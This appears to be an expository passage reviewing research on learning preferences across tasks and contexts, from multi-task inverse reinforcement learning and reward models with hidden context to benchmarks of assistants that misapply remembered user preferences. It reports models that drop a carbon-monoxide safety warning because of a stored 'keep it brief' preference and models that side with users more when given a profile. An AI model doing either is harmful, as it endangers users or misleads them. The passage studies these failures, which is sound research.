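5. Repeat many times, and average the reward functions using the weights.

A draw gets a large weight only if it explains the behaviour in every task, so evidence from one task affects the estimate for another. If the agent avoids a place in nineteen tasks, distributions that put little reward there gain weight, and the observer will expect the agent to avoid it in the twentieth.

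Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the model on simulated agents in small random environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task. They compared it with a method that assumed a single reward function for all the demonstrations. The hierarchical model's advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-reward method slowly got worse. A hierarchical model should produce this pattern, but the simulation favoured it because the reward functions came from a common distribution, as the model assumes. The researchers also scored both methods on the demonstrated tasks, so the test doesn't show how well the learned prior would predict behaviour in a new task.

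They found the logit formula hard to justify as a description of how agents act, so their second model replaces it with a prior on how much value the agent loses by not acting optimally. For example, an observer might say that a person probably loses less than 5 percent and almost certainly less than half. This is still an assumption about rationality, but people can argue about it more easily.

The same mathematics covers one agent who performs several tasks and several agents who perform the same task with different preferences. In both cases the observer has to know where one task ends and the next begins.

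### Sorting behaviour by objective

If the observer doesn't know which demonstrations share an objective, an algorithm can sort them into groups and fit a reward function to each group. Early methods needed the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed this requirement with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that always leaves some probability for a group that doesn't exist yet. Demonstration $m$ belongs to group $k$ with probability

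$$P(\text{group } k) \propto \begin{cases} n_k\,P(X_m\mid r_k) & \text{for an existing group}\\ \alpha\,P(X_m\mid r_{\text{new}}) & \text{for a new group}\end{cases}$$

Here $X_m$ is the recorded behaviour, $r_k$ is the group's reward function and $n_k$ is the number of other demonstrations in the group. A larger $\alpha$ makes new groups more likely.

Suppose an observer has recorded ten of someone's drives. The algorithm currently has six of them in a group whose reward function favours speed and three in a group whose reward function favours quiet roads. The turns in the tenth drive have a probability of 0.001 under the first reward function and 0.008 under the second. Under a reward function drawn at random from the prior, the probability averages 0.002. With $\alpha$ at 1, an assignment step for the tenth drive works like this:

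1. Propose a group at random, with a 60 percent chance of speed, a 30 percent chance of quiet roads and a 10 percent chance of a new group. A new group gets a reward function drawn from the prior.
2. If the proposed reward function explains the drive better than the current one, move the drive. If it explains the drive worse, move it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two explanations. A proposed move from speed to quiet roads always succeeds, and a proposed move back succeeds one time in eight.

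The algorithm does this for every drive, adjusts each group's reward function to fit the drives now in it, and repeats. If nothing else changed, the tenth drive would be in the speed group 19 percent of the time, in the quiet-roads group 75 percent and in a group of its own 6 percent, in proportion to $6\times0.001$, $3\times0.008$ and $1\times0.002$.

In any one round, the method pools all the evidence within each group and none across groups. Averaging over many rounds gives a blended estimate for drives that could belong to more than one group. The prior also favours large groups. With 90 speedy drives on record instead of six, the same quiet-looking drive would be assigned to the speed group in 78 percent of rounds. The method can therefore assign behaviour from a rarely recorded part of someone's life to a well-recorded part, unless the rare recordings are long or distinctive enough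 to outweigh the difference in numbers.

Choi and Kim tried the method on three simulated drivers with different preferences about lanes, speed and collisions. The table shows how much value a driver would lose by following the learned reward function instead of their own.

| Method | Loss, recorded drives | Loss, new drive | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate reward function for each drive | 0.52 | 0.41 | |
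| Clustering, at most three groups | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| Clustering, at most six groups | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.1 |

The second row shows negative transfer, with a loss almost nine times that of no pooling. The older clustering method had the correct limit of three groups but found only 2.2 on average, so it must often have merged drivers who wanted different things. The Dirichlet process did better than no pooling, but in a separate test with very few recordings per objective, grouping the recordings hardly helped.

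For a new drive, the method uses a mixture prior that assigns most of the probability to the reward functions already learned, in proportion to their group sizes, and the rest to the original prior. This allows for an unfamiliar objective, as the mixture models for baskets of patients do. But until the observer has seen some behaviour in a new context, group size is the only guide to which objective applies there.

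### Later work on multiple reward functions

These methods are more than a decade old, and later researchers have relaxed several of their assumptions. Choi and Kim assume that the objective stays the same throughout a recording. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides the observations into smaller groups so that a simple reward function can explain each group. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to learn reward functions that aren't simple weighted sums of features, again without knowing how many there are. The labyrinth model by Sheng and colleagues also lets a mouse's objective change during a recording.

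*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) starts from an observation of workers on a farm's onion-sorting line, who switched between two techniques. They sometimes picked up an onion to inspect it and sometimes rolled several along the belt to expose more of the surface, which was faster but less accurate. The paper's method groups demonstrations with a Dirichlet process and favours explanations with few groups. In simulation, with a robot in place of the worker, it recovered the reward functions behind both techniques more accurately than two earlier methods.

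It is less clear whether the workers had two objectives. Someone whose trade-off between speed and accuracy never changes might still inspect onions while the belt is slow and roll them when it fills up. The method would give this person two reward functions, because it looks for changes in the reward and the description of the situation leaves out how busy the belt is. Adding that information might reduce the two reward functions to one.

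### What a reward model learns when the context is missing

A reward model for a language model is usually given a prompt and two responses, but not the circumstances of the person who compared them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the model's input. It could be who the annotator is, or something about one annotator's situation, such as the day of the week.

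In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons of responses. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US award for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. The same can happen with data from one person. Someone who likes nuts and cooks for themselves four nights out of five, but for a friend with a nut allergy on the fifth, could train a recipe assistant to suggest nuts every night.

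Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard model ranks options by *Borda count*. This is a voting rule that, in effect, scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose someone always picks the response that suits them better at the time, and is in a hurry for 60 percent of their requests:

| Response | Value in a hurry | Value otherwise | Average value | Comparisons won |
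|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The short response has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. But the medium one wins more comparisons overall, because it beats the long one every time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores therefore put the medium response about 0.3 units of choice noise above the short one. A chatbot trained on these scores would give medium responses to someone who usually wants short ones.

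More data won't correct this, since the theorem assumes unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when the context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one response was. The standard model gets the ranking right if hidden context changes the value of every option in the same random way. That might be true of passing moods, but being in a hurry changes the value of long responses more than short ones.

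The researchers propose a model that can at least detect the problem. It gives each response a distribution of values instead of a single score, and estimates what share of the variation the visible information explains. They tested it on a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ones alone, and 0.53 when the model was given both without labels to distinguish them.

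A low share suggests that something is missing but doesn't identify it. Careless choices also lower the share, because the measure counts noise as a form of hidden context. An observer who saw a share of 0.53 would still need to find out whether different people disagree, whether each person wants different things at different times, or whether the annotators were tired.

### Telling the model the context

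The obvious remedy is to record the context and give it to the model. Pitis and colleagues show how the remaining error divides into two parts. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two responses, let $c$ be the true context and $\hat c$ the model's guess, and let hats mark the model's estimates:

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| \;+\; |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

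The model's error can be split into the error that remains when it knows the context and the effect of guessing the context wrongly. Suppose user5 values numbered study tips 1 unit less than prose, and a model that knows the topic estimates the difference as 0.8. If the model misclassifies the request as one about recipes, where it estimates that numbered steps are better by 2, its error is $0.2 + 2.8 = 3$. Collecting more of user5's choices about study tips would remove at most 0.2 of that error.

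Researchers built a dataset to test whether models use a stated context when judging which of two responses is better. In this dataset, the answer depends on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and each is better under one of two stated criteria. The data also include scenarios that imply a criterion without stating it, such as a student preparing for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and people who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with at least 95 percent of the labels.

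| Model | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same model after training with contexts | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Reward models did not always adjust their scores to the context. In one test, the instructions asked for bad responses, and the models scored pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The ordinary reward model still gave the higher score to the response people had liked in 65 percent of comparisons. Training with contexts lowered this to 52 percent, but a model that followed the instructions would be close to zero. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

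The gains were also much smaller on real comparisons that came without a context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, the trained model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. Accuracy reached 90.9 percent when GPT-4 also saw which response the person chose, but a context written with that knowledge may reveal the choice.

Pitis and colleagues then asked whether one description of a person could be used for many prompts. They wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred each profile from a few of those choices, and the trained reward model used the inferred profile to predict choices on prompts that were not in its training data.

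| Choices used to infer the profile | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| 2 | 63.7% |
| 8 | 69.6% |
| 32 | 76.2% |
| True profile given | 80.3% |

An inferred profile pools one person's choices across all their requests, and here that worked well. But each simulated user had a single profile for every request, so there was no context in which pooling could have gone wrong. A real person who writes formally to clients and casually to friends would be a harder test.

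### Mixtures with weights that depend on the context

Another approach learns several reward functions from unlabelled comparisons and lets the context decide how much each one counts. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use the model

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r_k(x,a)-r_k(x,b))\big)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r_k$ is one of $K$ reward functions and $w_k(x)$ is its weight. An ordinary mixture uses the same weights for every prompt. Here a small network sets them, so a request for a joke can give more weight to a reward function that favours humour.

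After learning the reward functions, MiCRo adjusts their weights using a small number of comparisons that come with a stated context. It multiplies each function's weight by a power of the probability that function gave to the actual choice. If two functions start with equal weights and gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the actual choice, their weights become 80 and 20 percent when the exponent is 1, which is the same as Bayes' rule. The network then learns to produce weights like these from the prompt and the context, so it can also set them for new contexts.

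Shen and colleagues used 50 labelled examples per criterion for this step. They tested MiCRo on the reversal data from Pitis and colleagues and on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated for qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

| Training data → test data | One reward function | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 → HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| Reversal data → reversal data | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
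| HelpSteer2 → reversal data | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Larger general dataset → reversal data | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The last two rows are the most useful for an observer, because they test criteria from a dataset that the model wasn't trained on. MiCRo still performs better, but with the larger training set its advantage over a single reward function is only about one percentage point. The single reward function did much worse when trained on the reversal data than on other data, probably because those comparisons contradict one another once the context is removed.

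Accuracy on the reversal data was higher when the researchers set the weights using 16 labelled choices per criterion from the test set (89.7 percent) than when the network set them from the stated context (82.2 percent).

The MiCRo paper describes the hidden groups as subpopulations of people, but the data don't show which comparisons came from the same person, so a reward function that favours short responses could equally reflect what everyone prefers when busy. An observer therefore can't use MiCRo to find out whether one person's preference for short responses at work will carry over to home.

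### Inferring a criterion from a few examples

A reward model can also infer what someone wants from examples in its input, with no further training. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a model to evaluate a new pair of responses given 1 to 16 comparisons that reflect the same criterion. It outputs the probability that one response is better and a measure of how much evidence supports that probability. During training, a penalty pulls the output towards neutral, but less strongly when there are more examples, much as shrinkage weakens with more data.

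On RM-Bench, a test that covers chat, safety, code and mathematics, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5 percent with one example to 67.6 percent with eight and 70.8 percent with 64. A conventional reward model that uses no examples scored 70.2 percent, so for ordinary judgements the model needs many examples to match it. The advantage appears when someone's criterion is unusual, because a fixed model can't adapt to it. When given reversed examples, in which the more harmful or less honest response always won, the model followed the reversed criterion on up to 89 percent of new pairs.

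The examples and the new pairs in RM-Bench came from the same domain, but another test used different domains. Hong and colleagues took examples from a safety dataset, reversed a fraction of them, and measured how often the model reversed its judgement on moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the fraction of judgements reversed differed from the fraction of examples reversed by 7.6 percentage points on average.

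The test treats a perfect match as the ideal result, so in effect it scores the model on complete pooling. But if someone's answers about safety are unusual for reasons that apply only to safety, the model should ignore them when responding to a moral dilemma. Similarly, if half of someone's examples favour caution and half favour openness, the person may be undecided on every topic, or may want caution about medicine and openness about history. The test rewards a model that follows each criterion half the time, which would be wrong for both medicine and history if the person's preference depends on the topic.

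*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a simplified, single-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) can keep making errors about a new person even when given unlimited comparisons as examples, and argues that response times can fix this. The limit seems to come from the simplified network rather than the comparisons, because an ordinary logit model could recover the person's weights in the paper's setting if it had enough varied comparisons.

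### Priorities that shift during a task

Priorities can also change partway through an activity. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person queuing for food who is patient at first but becomes willing to push in as hunger grows and time runs out. Their method, *Dynamic Preference Inference*, gives a simulated agent a probability distribution over how much weight to put on each of its goals. The agent updates the distribution from its last few observations, considers several possible sets of weights, and acts on the one it expects to yield the most value.

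In a simulated maze, the agent had to reach an exit while dealing with deadlines, hazards and limited energy, any of which could suddenly change. It succeeded in 59 percent of attempts, compared with about 1 percent for an agent with fixed weights. Agents with hand-written rules for changing the weights almost never succeeded. In the queue, the new method succeeded 40 percent of the time and the best alternative 25 percent.

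The agent is working out its own priorities here, and nobody's preferences are being inferred from their choices. The difference matters because of what the method counts as evidence. If $\omega_i$ is the weight on goal $i$ and $G_i$ is the reward the agent expects to get on that goal, a set of weights gains probability in proportion to

$$\exp\Big(\beta\sum_i \omega_i G_i\Big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the evidence counts. The agent therefore comes to care about whatever it is likely to achieve. Suppose a traveller may weight time and comfort either 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.8. A delay lowers the expected reward to 1 for time, while comfort stays at 3. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula makes the weights that favour comfort 3.3 times as probable relative to the others, even though the traveller hasn't made a choice. Most people on a late train care about time as much as they ever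 did.

This may be a sensible way for an agent to avoid wasting effort on goals it can't reach. An observer of a person could also use weights that change with recent events, but should update them from the person's choices. The observer should also consider whether the weights need to change at all. Success in the maze is measured the same way before and after every event, so an agent whose only objective is to reach the exit would have good reason to hurry when the deadline moved.

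### Varying people and contexts together

The methods differ in whose evidence they combine and in how far their tests go beyond the training data.

| Method | Shares evidence across | Does the test use a new context? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical prior (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf) | One agent's tasks, or several agents | No, the demonstrated tasks |
| Dirichlet process (Choi and Kim) | Recordings with similar rewards, from one agent or several | A new recording of the same driving task |
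| Maximum-entropy clustering (Arora and colleagues) | Recordings with similar rewards, from one worker or several | No, the same sorting task |
| Distributional model (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | People and contexts, without separating them | No |
| Stated context (Pitis and colleagues) | People and contexts, using the description | New prompts with similar synthetic contexts |
| Inferred profile (Pitis and colleagues) | One simulated user's requests | New prompts |
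| MiCRo (Shen and colleagues) | People and contexts, without separating them | Yes, criteria from another dataset |
| Learning from examples (Hong and colleagues) | Many people in training, then the examples supplied | Mostly no, but one test moves from safety to moral dilemmas |
| Dynamic Preference Inference (Cao and colleagues) | One simulated agent's changing circumstances | No, the same simulated environments |

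None of these tests tracks real people across contexts. Yu and colleagues, whose data include user5, do treat preferred style as varying with both the user and the prompt. To measure how much a person's own choices add, a test would need several people's choices in each of several contexts, labelled by person and context.

A researcher could hide all of one person's choices in one context and predict them in three ways: from other people's choices in that context, from the person's own choices elsewhere, and from both. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer prose for study tips. A model that predicts prose for that person may seem to have adapted to them when it has only learned what most people want. The person's choices elsewhere are useful only if adding them makes the prediction better than one based on other people's choices alone.

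Hiding a context for everyone would instead test whether the model can work out from a description how people's preferences change there, as MiCRo does with new criteria. A method could pass this test and still fail to predict how user5 differs from other people, or the reverse, so averaging results over both kinds of missing data could hide a serious weakness.

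## What happens when an assistant carries a preference into the wrong setting?

An assistant with a memory can apply what someone said in one conversation to every later one. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gives the example of a user with a generator and an attached garage who asks where to set the generator up out of the rain. The assistant replies, "Under an eave or awning," leaving out the warning about carbon monoxide, and the user can't tell from the reply that anything is missing. A stored preference such as "keep it brief" can cause this kind of omission, even if the user was talking about something else when they said it.

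### How a remark becomes a standing preference

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main commercial assistants remember users. They extract short statements about the user from past conversations, either after each message (ChatGPT) or at the end of a session (Claude). When the user starts a new conversation, the assistant places these statements before the question as ordinary text. The simplest design, which many deployed systems use, inserts all the statements whatever the question is.

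This can amount to complete pooling, because every stored preference is applied in the same way in every context. The notes also leave out information that a statistical model would need. If the assistant saved "prefers numbered steps" for user5, the note would not show that the evidence came from forty choices about recipes, or that user5 chose against numbered steps in both choices about studying. Without the context and the amount of evidence, the assistant can't work out how far to shrink an estimate, so it has to rely on general knowledge about people.

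Users don't always want an assistant to carry information from one task to another. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software work with ChatGPT's memory, participants liked personalisation that saved them effort but disliked it when ChatGPT drew on unrelated tasks. Several noticed that it had stored details they cared little about from one-off conversations. Participants tended to prefer memory limited to one project, which would rule out pooling between projects.

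### Three kinds of error

A stored preference can be wrong for a new setting in three ways:

- **It doesn't hold there.** Someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep.
- **It is irrelevant there.** Someone who likes lively parties asks for a present for their cat.
- **It still holds, but the recipient's norms outweigh it.** Someone who enjoys jokes and emojis asks for a letter to a court clerk.

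Each error needs a different remedy. Evidence about what this user listens to at bedtime would prevent the mistake about music. The assistant would avoid the joke to the clerk if it knew how people write to courts, and more evidence about the user's sense of humour would not help. It would avoid the mistake about the cat's present simply by reading the question sensibly.

### Playful preferences in formal letters

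*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, March 2026) mainly tests whether models respect a recipient's norms. It uses 10 invented users and 39 recipient-task pairs, such as resolving a discrepancy with a tax agent. Each user's memory contains about 152 statements, five of which are preferences about a persona, a format, a tone, habits such as emojis, and a nickname. The model writes the whole message, and a second model, DeepSeek-R1, judges whether it reflects each of the five preferences, for a total of 1,950 judgements (10 × 39 × 5).

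Human annotators decided in advance which preferences suited which messages. For example, bold type is fine in a letter to a tax agent, but a humorous tone isn't. On average, 3.3 of the five preferences were unsuitable. The *misapplication rate* is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied, and the *appropriate application rate* is the share of suitable ones that it applied. The two rates would be equal if a model applied preferences regardless of context.

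The table shows both rates for four of the ten models, with the original prompt and with an added instruction to be selective.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 12.80% | 88.69% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 40.68% | 87.63% | 84.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 14.04% | 87.93% | 84.75% |
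| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 21.52% | 87.33% | 86.55% |

With the original prompt, Gemini 3 Pro came very close to complete pooling. One tested model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models, which date from 2025 or earlier, could list every stored preference when asked, so poor recall doesn't explain the errors.

The four models in the table applied almost the same share of suitable preferences, but the share of unsuitable ones they applied ranged from 41 to 86 percent. This doesn't fit well with Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that current models treat preferences as rules to enforce everywhere, and that models which apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 was evidently more selective than Gemini 3 Pro, and not just less likely to personalise.

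### Is an instruction enough?

Under the original prompt, stored memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", so some of the misuse may have resulted from the models following instructions. The added instruction was to include only preferences that suited the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms.

For Gemini 3 Pro, this removed an average of about 2.4 unsuitable preferences and 0.06 suitable ones per message. The trade-off is worthwhile unless leaving out a suitable preference is more than 30 times as bad as including an unsuitable one.

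Yoon and colleagues are right that prompting doesn't fully solve the problem. Even with two sentences of instruction added to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro still applied about 0.4 unsuitable preferences per message and DeepSeek V3.2 about 1.3. But the added sentences prevented 85 percent of Gemini's errors, so it could usually identify which preferences were out of place. For formal letters, at least, the original prompt seems to have caused much of the problem.

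The effect of reasoning before answering also appears to depend on the prompt. With the original prompt, turning reasoning on made models in the two families that Yoon and colleagues compared apply both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often. In some of the reasoning, the models listed the stored preferences as requirements and ticked them off. With the selective instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B applied fewer unsuitable preferences and more suitable ones than the version without reasoning.

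### Personal details that don't bear on the question

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) focuses on memories that an answer shouldn't use. Its 1,700 items come from the long conversation histories of 20 speakers. Of the items, 418 are questions that don't call for personal information, 882 test whether the assistant keeps giving similar answers, and 400 test whether it flatters the user or agrees with falsehoods. Hu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, each without memory and with four different memory systems.

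Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. On questions completely unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 out of 100 without memory, 77.61 with a simple retrieval system, and between 37.97 and 48.15 with three more elaborate systems. The systems often retrieved memories that had little to do with the question, and the models then gave each word of the memories more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

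These falls make memory look worse than it is, because an assistant without memory can't misuse it. The repetition items, about half of the test, also penalise answers simply for resembling one another, although a user may want the same format every time. Some of Hu and colleagues' remedies improved the OP-Bench score by up to 20.0 percent, but they often lowered scores on a separate test of how well the assistant remembers the user, by as much as 8.5 percent.

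*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called PRISK that separates two sources of personal information: a profile with ten attributes, such as age, job, health and preferences, and a set of memories from earlier conversations. The researchers ran 13 models on about 3,000 test cases with neither source, each alone, and both. The study dates from August 2026, but its models range from Llama 3.1 (2024) to GPT-5.4 (2026).

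One score measures how well a model avoids irrelevant personal details. Another measures whether personalising an answer makes it narrower, using the share of options useful to the person that the answer includes. To calculate this second score, the researchers had models answer the same 100 open-ended questions for each of 50 invented people. They then collected all the options the models suggested, about 20 per question, and marked which ones would be useful to each person.

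| Model | Avoids irrelevant details: no information / profile / memories | Useful options included: no information / profile / memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 / 86.3 / 100 | 87.4% / 34.2% / 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 26.5 / 99.3 | 86.2% / 40.1% / 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 / 10.7 / 98.6 | 71.3% / 37.0% / 54.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 / 60.0 / 91.4 | 77.8% / 50.4% / 53.0% |

Profiles did more damage than memories, but the software inserted the profile every time and retrieved memories only if a first step judged that the question needed them. The difference may therefore have as much to do with how selectively the software inserted information as with the kind of information.

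GPT-5.4 rarely mentioned irrelevant details, but when given a user's profile, it left out about two thirds of the options that would have been useful to that person. A short list of well-chosen suggestions would also score badly on this measure, so a low score doesn't always mean harm. But the omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and health, which suggests that the models were partly relying on stereotypes.

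PRISK's third score, which measures resistance to taking the user's side, fell from 55.1 to 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model had a profile. This problem is related, but it concerns judgements and beliefs more than preferences.

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to consider first whether it needed the personal information. With both sources present, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9 percent. It seems much easier to stop a model from mentioning a preference than to stop the preference from shaping the answer.

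### Working out whether a preference applies

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents RPEval, a test in which models classify how a stored preference should affect the answer to a question. *Ignore* means the preference should have no influence, *support* means the answer should include it alongside general suggestions, and *dominate* means the answer should follow it. These labels correspond loosely to no, partial and complete pooling. The test set has 953 examples, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

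| Correct answers | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

All the models were told to judge whether the preference applied, but they still recognised few of the irrelevant ones. When classifying several preferences, people got the whole list right 73 percent of the time, while no model did so more than 6 percent of the time.

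Feng and colleagues propose a method that infers what the user wants from how they phrased the question. If $q$ is the question, $m$ the memory and $i$ a possible intention, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(i\mid q,m)\propto P(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m)$$

Suppose someone who likes strong rhythms asks for "music to help me sleep". From memory alone, the assistant might put the probability that they want strong rhythms at 70 percent. But if people who want strong rhythms would use this wording 5 percent of the time, and people who want something calm would use it 40 percent of the time, the probability falls to 23 percent.

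A language model can't supply these probabilities reliably, so the method uses rankings:

1. List the possible intentions, such as following the preference or ignoring it.
2. For each one, write the question that a user with that intention would ask, and rank the intentions by how closely this matches the real question.
3. Rank the intentions again by how plausible they are given the memory alone.
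4. Add the two ranks and choose the intention with the lowest total, breaking ties at random.

Ranks discard a lot of information. In the music example, the wording favours calm music and the memory favours strong rhythms, so each intention ranks first once and second once. The method would pick between them at random, although Bayes' rule gives calm music a 77 percent probability.

The method still beat the other prompts in one comparison, getting the whole list of preferences right in 24.0 percent of RPEval cases, against 6.7 percent for the best of the others. Feng and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80 percent of the failures they had collected from a commercial assistant. The gain over a plain prompt was smaller than the 80 percent figure suggests, since a plain prompt got every preference right in 48 percent of those cases and the method did so in 73 percent.

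Adding a reminder to judge whether each memory applied lowered the plain prompt's result from 48 to 13 percent. The selective instruction in BenchPreS may therefore not work as well elsewhere.

### Results on newer models

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) includes some later models. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request fixed but changes the situation, so that the model should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. They can afford it in one situation, but in the other their wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. The user still has the preference in the second situation, but the credit limit outweighs it.

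Lu and colleagues tested eight models in two ways. The models first chose from four prepared replies, and then wrote their own. The results for four of them were:

| Model | Chose the preference when it didn't fit | Followed it in both written answers | Both written answers suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.7% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
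| Grok 4.6 | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the ordinary coffee when it had to pick from prepared replies. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. A test that only has models choose between prepared replies would therefore miss most of the problem.

A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with two suitable answers from 17.9 to 26.8 percent, a smaller improvement than in BenchPreS. This may be because the norms of a letter to a tax agent are obvious, while a model has to work out what low credit on a wristband means for a coffee order.

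The scoring is also strict. A pair fails if either answer fails, and even slight reliance on the preference counts against a model that should set it aside. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities without choosing one. The low success rates therefore don't mean that four fifths of the individual answers were bad. They also don't show whether models have improved since BenchPreS, because the two tests use different tasks and scores.

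### What users say about their own memories

The tests above rely on researchers or other models to decide when a preference should count. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, one with nine of the person's memories and the other with none. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.

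| Instruction about memories | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

When memory changed an answer a lot, the change was about as likely to displease people as to please them. These figures don't show how memory affects an average conversation, because the researchers picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory changed the answer most.

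Automatic judges chose answers with memories much more often than people did. Among the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memories 45.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 81.1 percent for a standard reward model. Training an assistant on such judges' choices would probably teach it to over-share.

The researchers then trained a reward model on people's own judgements. It compares the two answers on 12 features, such as length and unwarranted assumptions about the user, and combines the differences in a logit model. It predicted 72.8 percent of the strong preferences of people it hadn't seen, compared with 58.1 percent for GPT-5.2. There may be little room to improve, because when ten people repeated some of the comparisons three days later, they kept their strong preferences 73.9 percent of the time.

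Much of the model's accuracy didn't depend on its memory features. The number of headings and the length of the answer had the largest weights, and the model still reached 67.0 percent accuracy without any memory features. It also uses the same weights for everyone and for every kind of request, so it can't learn that one person welcomes personal details when planning a holiday but not when asking about their health.

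### What the tests leave out

Most of the users in these tests are invented, so the benchmark designers decide whether a preference carries over. Because the right answer depends on the person, the tests are worse at detecting preferences that don't hold in a new setting than at detecting irrelevant details and broken norms. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) moves closer to real users by drawing on anonymised records of what people engaged with.

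The cases also tend to be clear-cut. Yoon and colleagues started with 49 pairs of recipient and task and dropped ten. One was a message to a former partner about shared responsibilities, which they removed because the right tone depends on the relationship. They also kept only preferences on which all three annotators agreed. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but real assistants will face many of the cases the test excludes.

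Models are more reliable as judges in some tests than in others. DeepSeek-R1 only had to decide whether a message reflected a preference, and it agreed with a human annotator in 88.67 percent of 300 cases. Deciding whether an answer should have used a preference is harder. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) found that people recognised 94.4 percent of answers that neglected a relevant preference, while the best model with published results recognised 63.9 percent. The five models they tested labelled 26.6 percent of such answers as using too much personal information. A judge with that tendency would overcount answers that use too much personal information and miss some that use too little.

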